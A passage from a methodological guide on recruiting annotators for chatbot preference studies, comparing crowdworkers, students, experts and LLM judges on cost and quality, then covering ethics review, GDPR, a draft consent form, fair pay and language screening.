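Donhauser and colleagues also trained language models on each group's majority labels and tested the models against 924 sentences that two experienced annotators had labelled. On the harder task, a version of Meta's Llama scored 65.5 after training on the crowd's labels, 69.3 on the students' and 71.5 on an expert's, so the students had not merely agreed on the same mistakes. On the easier task, the three scores lay between 85.6 and 86.4 although the students had agreed so much less, probably because majority voting had removed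 most of the two students' errors.

The crowdworkers finished each study within two days and cost about £0.41 per sentence for three sets of labels, including the platform's fees. The students were not paid wages but took several weeks.

### What a usable label costs

A low price per label can mislead if the team has to throw many labels away. Hartmann's figures show how much depends on what one counts:

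| Cost per 100 labels | Crowdworkers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | $40.98 | $68.75 |
| Correct labels, counting everyone's work | $59.82 | $85.13 |
| Labels from people who passed the attention check (estimated) | at most about $51 | at least $68.75 |
| Labels from people in Hartmann's final selection | $93.33 | about $241 (estimated) |

Hartmann discarded 23 of the 41 crowdworkers who had claimed language skills. All 41 had earned their pay, so 100 usable labels from the remaining 18 cost $40.98 × 41/18 = $93.33. Hartmann therefore calls the students, at $68.75, the cheaper option.

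A hundred correct crowd labels cost about $93.33/0.785 = $119 if one counts only the people Hartmann kept, whose average accuracy was 78.5%. Dividing the price by the accuracy of all 41 workers gives $40.98/0.685 = $59.82, which makes the crowd look cheaper again, but this figure includes correct labels from the 23 people whose work Hartmann threw away. Some of those labels were lucky guesses. A person who picks at random among three equally common categories is right a third of the time, but a researcher without an answer key cannot tell which of the guesses are right.

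The figure of $93.33 is unfair to the crowd in another way. Hartmann first removed everyone who scored below chance on a few attention-check items, about eight of the 48 students and self-declared language experts. Hartmann then kept only the more accurate half of the rest, which removed many people who had paid attention and left only two of the seven students. If the students' cost also had to cover discarded people, it would be $68.75 × 7/2, or about $241. If Hartmann had stopped after the attention check, the crowd would have been cheaper. Even if all eight people who failed were crowdworkers, the crowd's cost would have been $40.98 × 41/33, or about $51.

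If a label costs c and a team can use a share r of the labels it pays for, each usable label costs c/r. At Hartmann's prices, and if every student's work is usable, crowdworkers are cheaper as long as the team can use the work of at least 40.98/68.75, or about 60%, of them.

The team usually cannot avoid this cost by refusing to pay for poor work. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out that academic researchers normally have to pay everyone who completes a study. Careless workers on Mechanical Turk can therefore keep a low rejection rate, which is the platform's main screening measure.

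Collecting several labels per comment can also make up for lower accuracy. Suppose three crowdworkers label each comment, each is right 68.5% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the two wrong categories. A majority vote, with ties broken at random, would be right about 80% of the time. That would match the accuracy of one of Hartmann's students, but cost $123 per 100 comments instead of $69. The true accuracy would probably be lower, because some comments confuse nearly everyone and the crowdworkers' errors are therefore unlikely to be fully independent.

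### Attention in student pools and on platforms

Students who need course credit may have little interest in the task. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave the same short survey to psychology students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and to people from four online sources. They classed a respondent as high-quality if the person failed at most one of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, gave no nonsensical comments and did not admit to answering carelessly. They also looked for signs that someone had taken the survey twice.

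| Source | High-quality respondents | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 67.9% | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch | 62.0% | $2.00 |
| Qualtrics | 53.2% | $8.17 |
| Psychology students | 52.8% | none (course credit) |
| Mechanical Turk | 26.4% | $4.36 |

The platforms took days to supply their respondents, while the students took a 14-week semester.

The students' overall figure probably makes them look less attentive than they were. Many quit the survey and restarted it, so only 77% had a unique identifier, and the classification counted this against them. But they also did worse than Prolific's workers on measures that depend more directly on attention. Among the students, 73% could say which video they had just watched, compared with 83% on Prolific. When the survey repeated a question, the two answers correlated at 0.69 for the students and 0.87 for Prolific's workers.

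These rankings can change quickly. In an attention check in late 2013, 95% of Mechanical Turk workers noticed an instruction hidden in a block of text, compared with 39% of psychology students who took the same kind of survey unsupervised. The workers had good past records and may have learned to expect such checks. A decade later, Mechanical Turk came last in the comparison by Douglas and colleagues, who had also admitted only workers with good records. A team should therefore rely on recent evidence about the platform it plans to use, not on the reputation of crowdworkers in general.

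Students can also be very reliable. At the University of Geneva, 87.6% of students who did a memory task in a laboratory met every quality criterion. *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research* compares this group with students, Mechanical Turk workers and Prolific workers who did the task online. It concludes that who takes part matters more than whether they do the task in a laboratory or online.

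None of these tasks closely resembles reading long chatbot answers for an hour or more. The survey took about eight minutes, and someone who notices a trick question may still skim essays late in a long session. The results are better evidence of how many participants a study is likely to lose than of the quality of the remaining participants' preferences.

### Experts and language models

Some judgements may be too difficult for both students and crowdworkers. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) asked crowdworkers and English teachers to rate short stories written by people or by GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The teachers rated the human stories higher. Crowdworkers who saw one story at a time gave both kinds similar scores, but those who saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together rated the human one higher.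 This result is encouraging for pairwise studies, since annotators in them also compare two texts.

Many of the crowdworkers hardly read the stories. On average, 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story of up to 150 words and the four questions about it. The times recorded by Mechanical Turk were too long because they included time when workers had other tasks open. One worker's recorded average was 360 seconds per story, when the real figure was 22. Admitting only people with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate made no notable difference. Results also varied by day. When Karpinska and colleagues ran the same task with the same stories on three days with different workers, the average score for relevance was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third.

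Teachers cost more than crowdworkers. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) describes a later experiment of the same kind, in which teachers were paid $140 for 200 stories, or 70 cents per story, compared with 20 cents for Karpinska's crowdworkers. These teachers also clearly preferred the human stories, except on grammar. But GPT-2 was a weak writer by current standards, and even Karpinska's teachers took longer over its stories than over human ones and agreed less about them. It is therefore unclear how large the teachers' advantage over crowdworkers would be with current models, which write more fluently.

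*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of earlier research, reports that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge a text by its form more than its content. It cites evidence that they can assess some qualities well enough but struggle to say whether a text is useful or repetitive. In a preference study, such annotators would tend to favour the better-written answer even if it was less helpful.

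Researchers now also compare crowdworkers with language models. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) uses alpha to report how closely each agreed with experts who had scored summaries. On consistency, the crowd's median score had an alpha of −0.35, while Google's Gemma 3 reached 0.65. On fluency, both the crowd and the models agreed with the experts less than would be expected by chance. Alpha also falls when a group uses the scale differently from the experts, so a negative value does not necessarily mean that the crowd ranked the summaries in the opposite order.

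In a broader test, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about fiscal policy, and gave the same written rules to 13 models and 165 crowdworkers. For comparison, the three researchers, who are doctoral students in political science, also labelled the texts, without practice or discussion. On the seven tasks where they agreed most, their alpha with one another averaged 0.61. All but one of the models had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the researchers, and the crowdworkers consistently agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

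The size of the crowdworkers' shortfall is hard to generalize. Nakamura and colleagues showed each crowdworker only 20 texts, the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The three researchers also had training in common that the crowdworkers lacked, and they had prepared the rules. Clarifying the rules for one task raised the researchers' own alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64, a larger gain than many teams could get by changing annotators.

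High agreement between repeated runs of one model can be even weaker evidence of good labels than agreement between people, because the runs mostly repeat the same mistakes. Donhauser and colleagues ran one model five times on the restaurant reviews, and the labels had an agreement of 97.2 on the easier task and 90.2 on the harder one. But the Llama model did slightly worse after training on these labels than on the students'.

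Human mistakes can also reveal problems with the guidelines. The best model in Hartmann's study was right 94.5% of the time, ahead of the human majority vote at 86.2% and of every person except one student, who reached 95.7%. But people's comments revealed a flaw in the guidelines, which told annotators to treat "everyone" as plural. Many people reasoned that a statement about everyone is a general one, while the models tended to follow the rule as written. Hartmann decided to revise the categories.

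A model can predict people's average rating better than a typical rater does. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 chatbot responses. OpenAI's o3 had an alpha of 0.583 with their average score, while a single worker had an average alpha of 0.320 with the average of the others. Outperforming a single worker is not hard, because one person's score reflects their taste and lapses of attention, which largely cancel out in an average over several people. A team that replaced its annotators with the model would lose the differences between people and would have no way to notice when the model's prediction was wrong.

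### Preferences without an answer key

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the literary tastes of expert and general readers. They recruited 28 experts from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, and 516 college-educated general readers through Prolific. Both groups read pairs of short literary passages, one by a human writer and one by an AI model, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage in each pair and explained their choice in two or three sentences.

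The two groups had opposite preferences. When the models were given only a prompt, the results correspond to an AI win rate of about 27% among the trained writers and 57% among the general readers. The trained writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did (kappa of 0.41 against 0.08).

The general readers' low kappa is not enough reason to distrust them, because this task has no answer key. Some readers may have been careless, but Chakrabarty and colleagues randomized which side each passage appeared on, so careless clicks alone could not have put AI ahead. The trained writers' agreement may partly reflect a shared education. They had also written the human passages, and although nobody judged their own, they may have favoured the kind of prose their programmes teach.

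Which group to ask depends on the claim, and neither group is wrong. Changing the readers does not always reverse the result. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages (58% among the trained writers and 70% among the general readers).

The comparisons on pronouns and restaurant reviews therefore apply only partly to preference studies. Evidence about haste and misread guidelines remains relevant, because annotators still have to read both answers and understand the instructions, but evidence about accuracy does not apply to questions of taste. Hartmann could keep the more accurate half of the annotators because there was an answer key. A preference team that kept the half who agreed most with the majority would remove people with unusual tastes along with the careless ones, so it has to rely on checks with verifiable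 answers.

A team that recruits both groups to see whether their preferences differ needs many votes. Suppose students prefer model A 60% of the time and crowdworkers are evenly split. For a 90% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, the team needs about 515 independent votes from each group. The example team's 900 votes, split evenly, would give only 450 per group, and those votes would not be independent because each person votes 30 times.

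### Choosing by difficulty, deadline and vetting

When either crowdworkers or students would suit the claim, the choice depends mainly on how hard the task is, how soon the team needs the votes, and whether the team can check the annotators.

Crowdworkers from a platform that vets them are usually the better choice for a task that people can do after reading a page of instructions, such as choosing the answer they would rather receive. They can finish in days, and the results of Donhauser's easier task don't suggest that students would do better. The team should still start with a small batch and read the annotators' comments, because a misunderstanding like the one among Donhauser's students is much easier to correct before the main study than after it.

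Students are worth waiting for when the team has several weeks and the task takes some learning, such as checking answers against a set of definitions. They are most likely to have an advantage over crowdworkers if the team knows from their coursework that they have the necessary skill. The team can also meet them, let them practise on a few pairs and clear up misunderstandings. In a study of taste, the team should discuss only the instructions with them, not which answer is better.

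If the task is hard and the deadline is close, the team can pay crowdworkers to take a short test first. Suppose the team needs 30 annotators to judge 30 pairs each, at six minutes a pair and $16 an hour. It expects about two thirds of recruits to be reliable, the share Douglas and colleagues found on Prolific. If it recruited 45 people for the whole task and discarded the work of the 15 unreliable ones, it would waste 45 hours of work, or $720. A ten-minute test for all 45 would cost $120. The test will miss people who lose interest later, so the team also needs some checks during the main task. If hardly anyone passes, the task probably calls for experts rather than more crowdworkers or students.

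A team that cannot vet annotators should avoid an open crowd, even a cheap one. Douglas and colleagues found that only 26% of their Mechanical Turk respondents were high-quality. At that rate, a usable response costs almost four times the advertised price, and the team would not know which responses were usable. Students whom the researchers know are safer in that case, but two of Donhauser's students misread the guidelines, so students still need at least a trial batch.

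## Ethics review and informed consent

Before recruiting annotators, a team has to find out whether they count as research participants. If they do, an ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board) may have to review the study, and the team will usually need informed consent, which is agreement that people give freely after learning what the study involves and what will happen to their data. Employment, contract and privacy law may still protect annotators who are not research participants, as workers or volunteers.

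### Whether annotators are human subjects

In the United States, requirements for ethics review and informed consent depend mainly on the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with people. The Common Rule binds institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it, which includes most research universities but not necessarily a company that pays for its own study. The current version dates from 2018, and a later rule in the Federal Register (2024) made no substantive changes.

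The regulations cover only "research", which they define as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that compares two drafts of its own chatbot to decide which to release could argue that it is not doing research, but a team that plans to publish which model people prefer would find that hard to argue.

The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator" either obtains information by interacting with the person and then uses, studies or analyses it, or obtains or uses private information that identifies the person. Most of the difficulty in applying this definition to preference studies comes from the word "about", because an annotator's vote may be about the two answers rather than the annotator.

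Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that annotators can be human subjects in some studies and not in others. They first reason that if researchers label some sentences with parts of speech and then pay crowdworkers to label thousands more, either both groups are human subjects or neither is, because both do the same work.

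They conclude that neither is, for three reasons. Researchers who label sentences are not experimenting on themselves. Their labels help build a research tool and are not evidence about the labellers. And if supplying information made someone a human subject, every member of a research team would be one.

This argument is convincing for tasks that any competent person could do, such as checking whether an answer gives the right date, but it is weaker for preferences. A team that wants to know what users like cannot replace 30 users with three of its own researchers, whose tastes may differ. The annotators in such a study represent a larger population, and Kaushik and colleagues treat research on people who represent a population as a clear case of human-subjects research. Whether a study measures correctness or preference therefore affects its ethics review as well as its choice of annotators.

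Ethics boards disagree about what counts as human-subjects research, as Kaushik and colleagues show with two examples. Whittier College's board advises that interviews about things, products or policies may not count, such as asking students about cafeteria menus. By the same reasoning, a vote on two chatbots may not count either, because it is about a product. Loyola University's board counts any project that gathers data from people through surveys, interviews or similar methods and will publish the data, so the same vote would make the annotator a human subject. Shmueli and colleagues suggested in 2021 that all crowdwork for machine learning is human-subjects research, though only about 2% of the papers they examined mentioned ethics review or an exemption from it. A team should ask its own board, since another university's policy may not apply.

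### Exemptions from full review

Many preference studies with human subjects qualify for an exemption. One exemption in the Common Rule covers research that consists only of surveys, interviews, educational tests or observation of public behaviour. Another covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand. These must be brief, harmless and unlikely to offend or embarrass anyone, such as playing an online game. For either exemption, the study must also meet at least one of these conditions:

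- The team records the answers in a way that makes it hard to tell who gave them.
- The answers could not reasonably expose anyone to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation if they became known.
- The records do identify people, but the board has checked the protections for privacy and confidentiality in a limited review.

A study of cover letters and public-speaking tips would probably qualify as a survey. A study of abusive replies would be harder to call benign, because the researchers would have reason to expect some annotators to find the task offensive. A three-hour session may also be too long to count as "brief".

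It is less clear who decides that a study is exempt. Kaushik and colleagues write that researchers cannot decide this themselves and that a board must certify it, but the passage they cite requires board review only for exemptions that depend on a limited review. Applying to the board for an exemption is still sensible, since the institution may have stricter rules and an exemption usually takes less work than a full review. An exempt study does not have to meet all of the Common Rule's consent requirements, but its annotators still need to know what they are agreeing to.

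### Three uses of the same votes

Suppose the example team collects its 900 votes and calculates only model A's win rate. If the annotators checked answers against known facts, they would count as extra members of the research team under the reasoning of Kaushik and colleagues. If they voted for the answers they liked, boards would disagree about whether they were human subjects. Even if they were considered human subjects, the study would probably be exempt.

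If the team also records each annotator's age and compares younger people's votes with older people's, as Petrova and colleagues did, it is using the votes as evidence about the people who cast them. The annotators are then human subjects on almost any reading of the term. The same is true if the team publishes a comparison of how carefully students and crowdworkers read. A team whose board approved only the calculation of a win rate should go back to the board before starting such an analysis.

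A team may publish its votes with a code for each annotator, and other researchers may then use the codes to study the annotators. Kaushik and colleagues describe a similar case involving questions written by crowdworkers. The original researchers released the questions with anonymous codes and did not analyse the workers. Another group then trained models to predict which worker had written a given text, without ever contacting the workers. Perhaps neither group needed ethics review, although a single group doing both would have.

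This gap matters because a review would have examined how the original researchers treated the workers. Removing names later protects the workers' privacy but does not make up for low pay or a misleading explanation. Kaushik and colleagues therefore propose adding "releases" to the definition, so that a team planning to publish data that others could use to study the annotators would need approval before collecting it. A team could still keep its data private and split one study into two applications, so Kaushik and colleagues also want boards to review related studies together. They acknowledge the drawback that researchers often think of new questions only after seeing the data.

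### Legal bases in Europe

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. Votes stored under a Prolific ID are personal data even if the annotators are not human subjects under US regulations. The team needs a legal basis for using the votes, and consent is one of the six that the GDPR recognizes.

Two other legal bases for using personal data, "public interest" and "legitimate interest", are especially relevant to research. Baker Botts' *EDPB issues draft guidelines for use of personal data for scientific research*, a law firm's summary, explains that "public interest" must rest on EU or national law. This basis may suit a public university. "Legitimate interest" can cover both commercial and non-profit research, but the team must weigh its interest against those of the people concerned.

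Consent is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely, for a specific purpose and with enough information, and they may withdraw it at any time. Annotators who fear losing a job or a good grade if they refuse cannot consent freely. Consent is therefore a poor legal basis when the team has power over its annotators.

Consent to take part in a study is separate from the legal basis for using participants' data. Research ethics requires the example team to ask people whether they want to judge chatbots, but the team can still rely on legitimate interest to store their votes. It should then avoid telling annotators that it uses their data "with your consent", because that implies they can withdraw consent, when their right is instead to object to the use.

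The legal basis also affects what the team can do with the votes later. In draft guidelines on scientific research, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) explains that researchers may presume that scientific research is compatible with the data's original purpose. They must still check that the new use is lawful, though the original legal basis will often be enough. Consent to one study does not necessarily cover the next, and the law firm DLA Piper's *EDPB guidelines on scientific research* (2026) notes that the lawfulness requirement makes the presumption much less useful when the original basis was consent.

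The presumption does not cover data collected for research and later reused for a non-research purpose. If the example team collects votes for a paper and later wants to sell them to a company to train a chatbot, the team must assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

A team that cannot yet name all its future studies can ask for "broad consent" to an area of research, such as how people judge AI-written text. The European Data Protection Board expects additional safeguards when a team relies on broad consent. The team can also ask for "dynamic consent", where annotators agree to each new project separately. This gives annotators more control, but the team has to keep their contact details for longer.

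These rules may soon change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed in October 2026 on a position for simplifying data protection law. The proposal would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November, Science Europe asks lawmakers to base the definition on how people do the research, not on its expected practical use. Negotiations were still to come, and their outcome could affect whether a company's preference study benefits from the special rules for research.

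### What a consent form must say

For research that is not exempt, the Common Rule lists what researchers must tell participants. They must start with the key facts that would help someone decide whether to take part, and use language participants understand. The list omits some things an annotator would want to know, especially pay, but researchers must also give any information a reasonable person would want before deciding, which surely includes pay.

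| Item | What to tell annotators | Place in the Common Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | That this is research, and what it is for | Required |
| Task | What they will do, including any tests | Required |
| Duration | The total time, including screening | Required |
| Pay | How much, and what happens if they stop early or fail a check | Not listed separately |
| Distressing content | What might upset them, and how to skip it | Required as a foreseeable discomfort |
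| Data | What the team keeps, how confidential it is, and who may use it later | Required, with some conditions |
| Withdrawal | That they can refuse or stop without penalty, and how long they can have their votes deleted | The right to stop is required; a deadline is not listed |
| Contact | Whom to ask about the study and about their rights | Required |

The form must also mention any benefits that participants or others can expect. It may not ask participants to give up legal rights.

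Annotators can stop work at any time, but the team can delete their votes only while it knows whose they are. The deadline for withdrawing votes should therefore fall just before the team destroys the list that links codes to people. If consent is the legal basis for using the data, an earlier cutoff for the team's convenience would be hard to justify in Europe, because people can withdraw consent at any time.

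The following draft is for the example study, with crowdworkers who earn $16 an hour and take six minutes per pair:

> We are university researchers studying which of two chatbots people prefer. You can choose whether to take part.
>
> You will start with a ten-minute test. If you pass, you will read 30 questions with two answers each. For each question, you will choose the answer you prefer or call it a tie. This takes about three hours, and you can take breaks. A few questions check whether you are reading carefully. We ask you not to have a chatbot choose for you.
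>
> We pay $2.67 for the test, even if you do not pass, and $48 for the 30 questions. If you stop early, we pay $1.60 for each question you have finished. We will pay you even if we decide not to use your answers.
>
> Some questions are about illness or the death of a relative. You can skip any of these, and we will still pay you for them.
>
> We will keep your choices, the time you take, your age group and your first language. We will store them under a code, not your name. On 30 April we will delete the list that shows whose code is whose. We will then publish the choices and age groups without the codes. Anyone will be able to use them, including companies that train chatbots.
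>
> We will not tell you which chatbots you are comparing until everyone has finished. We will send you their names and the results by 15 April.
>
> You can stop at any time without giving a reason. You can ask us to delete your answers until 29 April. After that, we will not know which answers are yours.
>
> You can contact the lead researcher with questions about the study (name, email, telephone). You can contact the ethics board with complaints or questions about your rights (email, telephone).
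>
> ☐ I am at least 18 years old. I have read this page and agree to take part.

A team working under European law must also name its legal basis for using personal data and explain people's rights over their data, such as the right to see it and to complain to a regulator. These details can go on a second page so the main facts stay easy to find.

### When the annotators are students

When a teacher asks students to annotate, the students cannot be sure that refusing won't affect their grades, even if the teacher would never mark them down for it. The Common Rule requires researchers to minimise the possibility of "coercion or undue influence" when they ask for consent, but its consent provisions do not mention grades, so the research team and its review board have to work out how to apply this requirement in a classroom.

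Course credit, which Dorkin and colleagues gave their Estonian students, can also pressure students to take part. If judging chatbots is the only way to earn extra credit, a student who refuses may get a lower grade than one who agrees. The usual remedy is to offer another task that earns the same credit for about the same time and effort. In the example study, three hours of course exercises would be a fair alternative to three hours of annotation, but a long essay would not, because many students would choose annotation just to avoid it.

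Students' credit should not depend on passing attention checks or finishing every pair. Otherwise, students who wanted to stop halfway would have to give up credit for work they had already done.

Someone who does not grade the students should recruit them. A colleague can explain the study while the teacher is out of the room, collect the consent forms, and later give the teacher one list of everyone who earned credit. If the list does not show who annotated and who did the exercises instead, the teacher cannot tell who refused. If the teacher is also a researcher on the study, the colleague can replace students' names with codes before passing on any votes.

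A team that recruits both students and crowdworkers has to decide whether to give them the same consent form. Donhauser and colleagues used an identical questionnaire to explain their study to both groups and ask for consent, which kept the instructions consistent. The part about refusing should still fit each group, because crowdworkers need to know that leaving will not hurt their record on the platform and students need to know that it will not affect their grade.

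In Europe, the teacher's power over students also makes consent a doubtful legal basis for using their data. Relying on public interest or legitimate interest instead avoids that problem, but students still need a real choice about taking part.

### Withholding the purpose

Researchers sometimes hide part of a study's purpose because knowing it could change how people answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, studied whether rewording a prompt changes how well a language model performs. They suspected that much of the apparent change came from automatic marking too rigid to recognise a right answer in different words.

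Hua and colleagues hired three undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to check models' answers against the correct ones. For each question, the students marked a model's answers to 12 wordings of the prompt. The researchers told them that the work would appear in a research paper, but withheld its topic to avoid biasing them.

Keeping the study's topic from the students was sensible because students who knew that the researchers expected stable results might have marked the 12 answers more alike. The students' majority verdicts closely matched those of a language model that did the same marking (kappa of 0.92). Because the students did not know the topic, they are less likely to have produced this match to please the researchers.

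The students could also see exactly what the work involved, and the topic was harmless. They were probably extra members of the research team rather than human subjects by Kaushik and colleagues' reasoning, because any of the researchers could have checked the answers. The paper does not mention an ethics review, a consent form or a debriefing, although the study may have had all three. Hua and colleagues could perhaps have told the students a little more without biasing them, for example that the paper was about ways of marking chatbots' answers.

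The exemption for benign interventions covers a study that deceives its human subjects only if they agree beforehand to being unaware of or misled about its nature or purpose. Following the same principle, the draft form states that annotators will not learn the chatbots' names until later.

In research that is not exempt, a board can let the team omit information from the consent form only if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be done without the omission, and the omission does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the team must give participants the missing information afterwards.

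When a research team considers withholding a fact from annotators, it can ask whether knowing that fact might lead someone to refuse to take part. Few people would refuse to judge chatbots because they were not told the models' names or the researchers' hypothesis. Some would refuse if they knew that the answers included racist abuse, or that a company would use their votes to train its products, so the team has to disclose such facts from the start. It can tell annotators that the study includes attention checks without revealing which items they are. If the team is unsure about a fact, it can run a small pilot, reveal the fact at the end, and ask participants whether they would still have taken part.

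Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the team withheld and why. It corrects false impressions and lets people remove their votes once they know the full purpose, so it has to come before the deadline for deletion. The draft form gives annotators two weeks between the debriefing and that deadline. The team should also wait to debrief anyone until the last annotator has finished, so that early participants cannot tell later ones what the study is about.

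Debriefing cannot fully repair a serious omission. An annotator who has already read three hours of abuse cannot undo it by deleting the votes.

### Pay, screening time and rejected work

The advertised hourly rate can be higher than what annotators earn. Each of Hua's three students made about 3,600 judgements in roughly six hours and received a $75 gift card, the most their department allowed, or about $12.50 an hour. A cap on payments may be meant to stop money from pressuring people into a study, but here it also held down the hourly rate. Dividing the same work among four students would have raised the rate to about $16.67 an hour without exceeding the cap.

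Paying by the item has a similar problem. At $1.60 a pair, the example team pays $16 an hour to someone who takes six minutes per pair but $10.67 to someone who takes nine, so the most careful readers may earn the least. The team can time a pilot and set the price so that slower readers also earn a fair wage, or it can pay for the time people need.

Unpaid waiting can lower earnings further. In 2025, the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reported on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. But 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time.

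Someone with the median wage and hours earns $435 a week. If they also spend eight unpaid hours waiting for tasks, they earn $11.76 for each hour at the computer. The union has an interest in documenting poor conditions, and the 160 respondents may not be typical of all data workers. Many of them work for contractors, so the figures are more relevant to vendor annotators than to people who do occasional studies on Prolific.

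The survey also weakens Kaushik and colleagues' conclusion that employment law and other labour protections, not research ethics, should protect annotators who are not human subjects. The conclusion is reasonable in principle, but these measures give little protection to people who often wait without pay. A team that hires through a vendor should therefore ask what the annotators themselves are paid, and whether this covers training and waiting.

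Screening also takes people's time. Leaving the example study's ten-minute test unpaid would save the team $120 out of $1,560, or about 8%, but the 15 people who fail would earn nothing. People who take many unpaid tests can lose much more. For example, someone who passes one ten-minute test in three, and gets half an hour of work at $16 an hour from each pass, earns $8 for a full hour of tests and work.

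When a researcher rejects an annotator's work, the annotator loses the fee and their approval rate falls, which many researchers use as a filter. If a study requires a rate of 99%, a worker needs 99 approved tasks to offset a single rejection, so one mistaken rejection can shut a careful worker out of other jobs.

A team should decide whether to pay someone separately from whether to use their votes. It can exclude people who fail its attention checks and still pay them, since a failed check may come from a confusing question or a short lapse. If the team plans to reject work in extreme cases, such as submissions from an automated program, it should explain the rule beforehand and give people a way to appeal.

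### Signing a form or accepting a website's terms

The Common Rule normally requires participants to sign a consent form and receive a copy. An electronic signature is enough, and a review board can waive the signature in some cases. By contrast, the *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) of Arena, a public voting site, treats any use of the site, even just browsing, as acceptance of the terms. A separate document, Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025), describes the site's research uses.

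| | Draft consent form | Arena's terms and privacy policy |
|---|---|---|
| How people agree | By ticking a box below the explanation | By using the site |
| Pay | $48 for about three hours | None; users may not accept payment for votes |
| Later uses | Anyone may use the published votes | Arena may use what people enter for any legal purpose, permanently |
| Deletion | On request until a stated date | On request where the law gives this right, if Arena can verify who is asking |
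| Legal claims | No restriction | Mostly private arbitration, unless people opt out within 30 days; liability usually limited to $100 |

Accepting terms has some advantages over signing a consent form. A website could hardly collect millions of votes if every visitor had to sign one. Visitors are also under less pressure than students or paid workers because they lose no money or course credit by leaving. They can see what the task involves before voting, and most questions carry little risk.

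The main weakness is that people can agree without learning anything about the research. Someone who opens Arena's site has accepted the terms before having a chance to read them. The information is also hard to piece together. Arena says in its FAQ that it removes identifying details from any conversations it publishes, but warns in its privacy policy that published data may include personal information and that others may copy it, so a visitor who reads only the FAQ gets a more reassuring picture.

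For research on European visitors' data, Arena relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, and on consent where the law requires it. These visitors also have the right to object to the use of their data or ask the company to delete it. But Arena may be unable to verify the identity of people who have no account, and it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

Arena's terms ask users to waive legal rights, which the Common Rule does not allow in a consent form for non-exempt research. Arena does not necessarily violate the law, because the Common Rule does not apply to every private company. But a university team that builds its own voting site should not copy them unchanged.

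The team could instead show visitors a short notice before their first vote. The notice would explain who runs the study, what the site records, whether the team will publish the conversations, and how to ask for deletion. It would link to the full terms, and visitors would press a button to agree. The notice is especially important if the team plans to publish the data, because the Common Rule exempts later research on publicly available information, even if it identifies people. Other researchers may therefore never have to ask the visitors for permission.

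## Testing language proficiency

After people agree to take part, the team has to check whether they know the language well enough to judge the answers. Annotators have to understand the prompt, because a well-written answer can still fail to address it. They have to notice errors, such as a wrong tense or a missing "not". They may also have to judge whether a text sounds natural, since a grammatical sentence can still be one that nobody would say.

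People can understand a language without being able to judge whether a text sounds natural. Someone who learned Korean as an adult may follow a recipe without noticing that it reads like a translation. Readers who aren't fluent can also misunderstand short texts. When Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Annotation*, asked language learners whether Korean film reviews were positive, learners misunderstood one whose writer had left out the full stop between "The story is difficult" and "worth watching". A study of correctness depends mainly on comprehension, while a study of which model writes better Korean also needs annotators who can tell whether the text sounds natural.

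### Evidence of proficiency

The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Country of residence | Probable contact with the language | Some residents do not speak it, and many speakers live elsewhere |
| Self-declared first language | Probable use since childhood | Easy to claim, and no proof of reading skill |
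| Stated level (A1 to C2) | What people think they can do | Equally easy to claim |
| Certificate | A measured score in a standard exam | May be old, and rarely covers the study's kind of text |
| Test that mirrors the task | Performance on a sample of the work | A friend or a chatbot can take it |
| Interview | Fluency on the spot, from an identifiable person | Slow, and tests speech more than reading |

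For *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, researchers recruited Mechanical Turk workers from countries that matched each language. They could not find native speakers of Yoruba and Japanese living in their countries of birth, so they hired some who lived abroad. A strict country filter would have excluded these speakers and admitted residents of Japan who cannot read Japanese.

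A declared first language is better evidence, but a worker who sees that a study admits only Estonian speakers can falsely claim to be one to get paid work. It is hard to know how often this happens, since people who lie to qualify have no reason to admit it. False claims do more damage when fewer workers speak the language. Suppose 1% of the workers who don't speak a language would claim it to qualify for a study. If 500 of a platform's 1,000 workers speak the language, there will be about five false claims and 500 true ones. If only 20 speak it, there will be about ten false claims and 20 true ones, so about a third of the claimants cannot do the work.

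The team can reduce the temptation to falsely claim proficiency by asking about languages in a general questionnaire before it reveals which one it needs. Honest declarations can also be misleading, since someone who spoke Turkish at home but went to school in German may read Turkish slowly.

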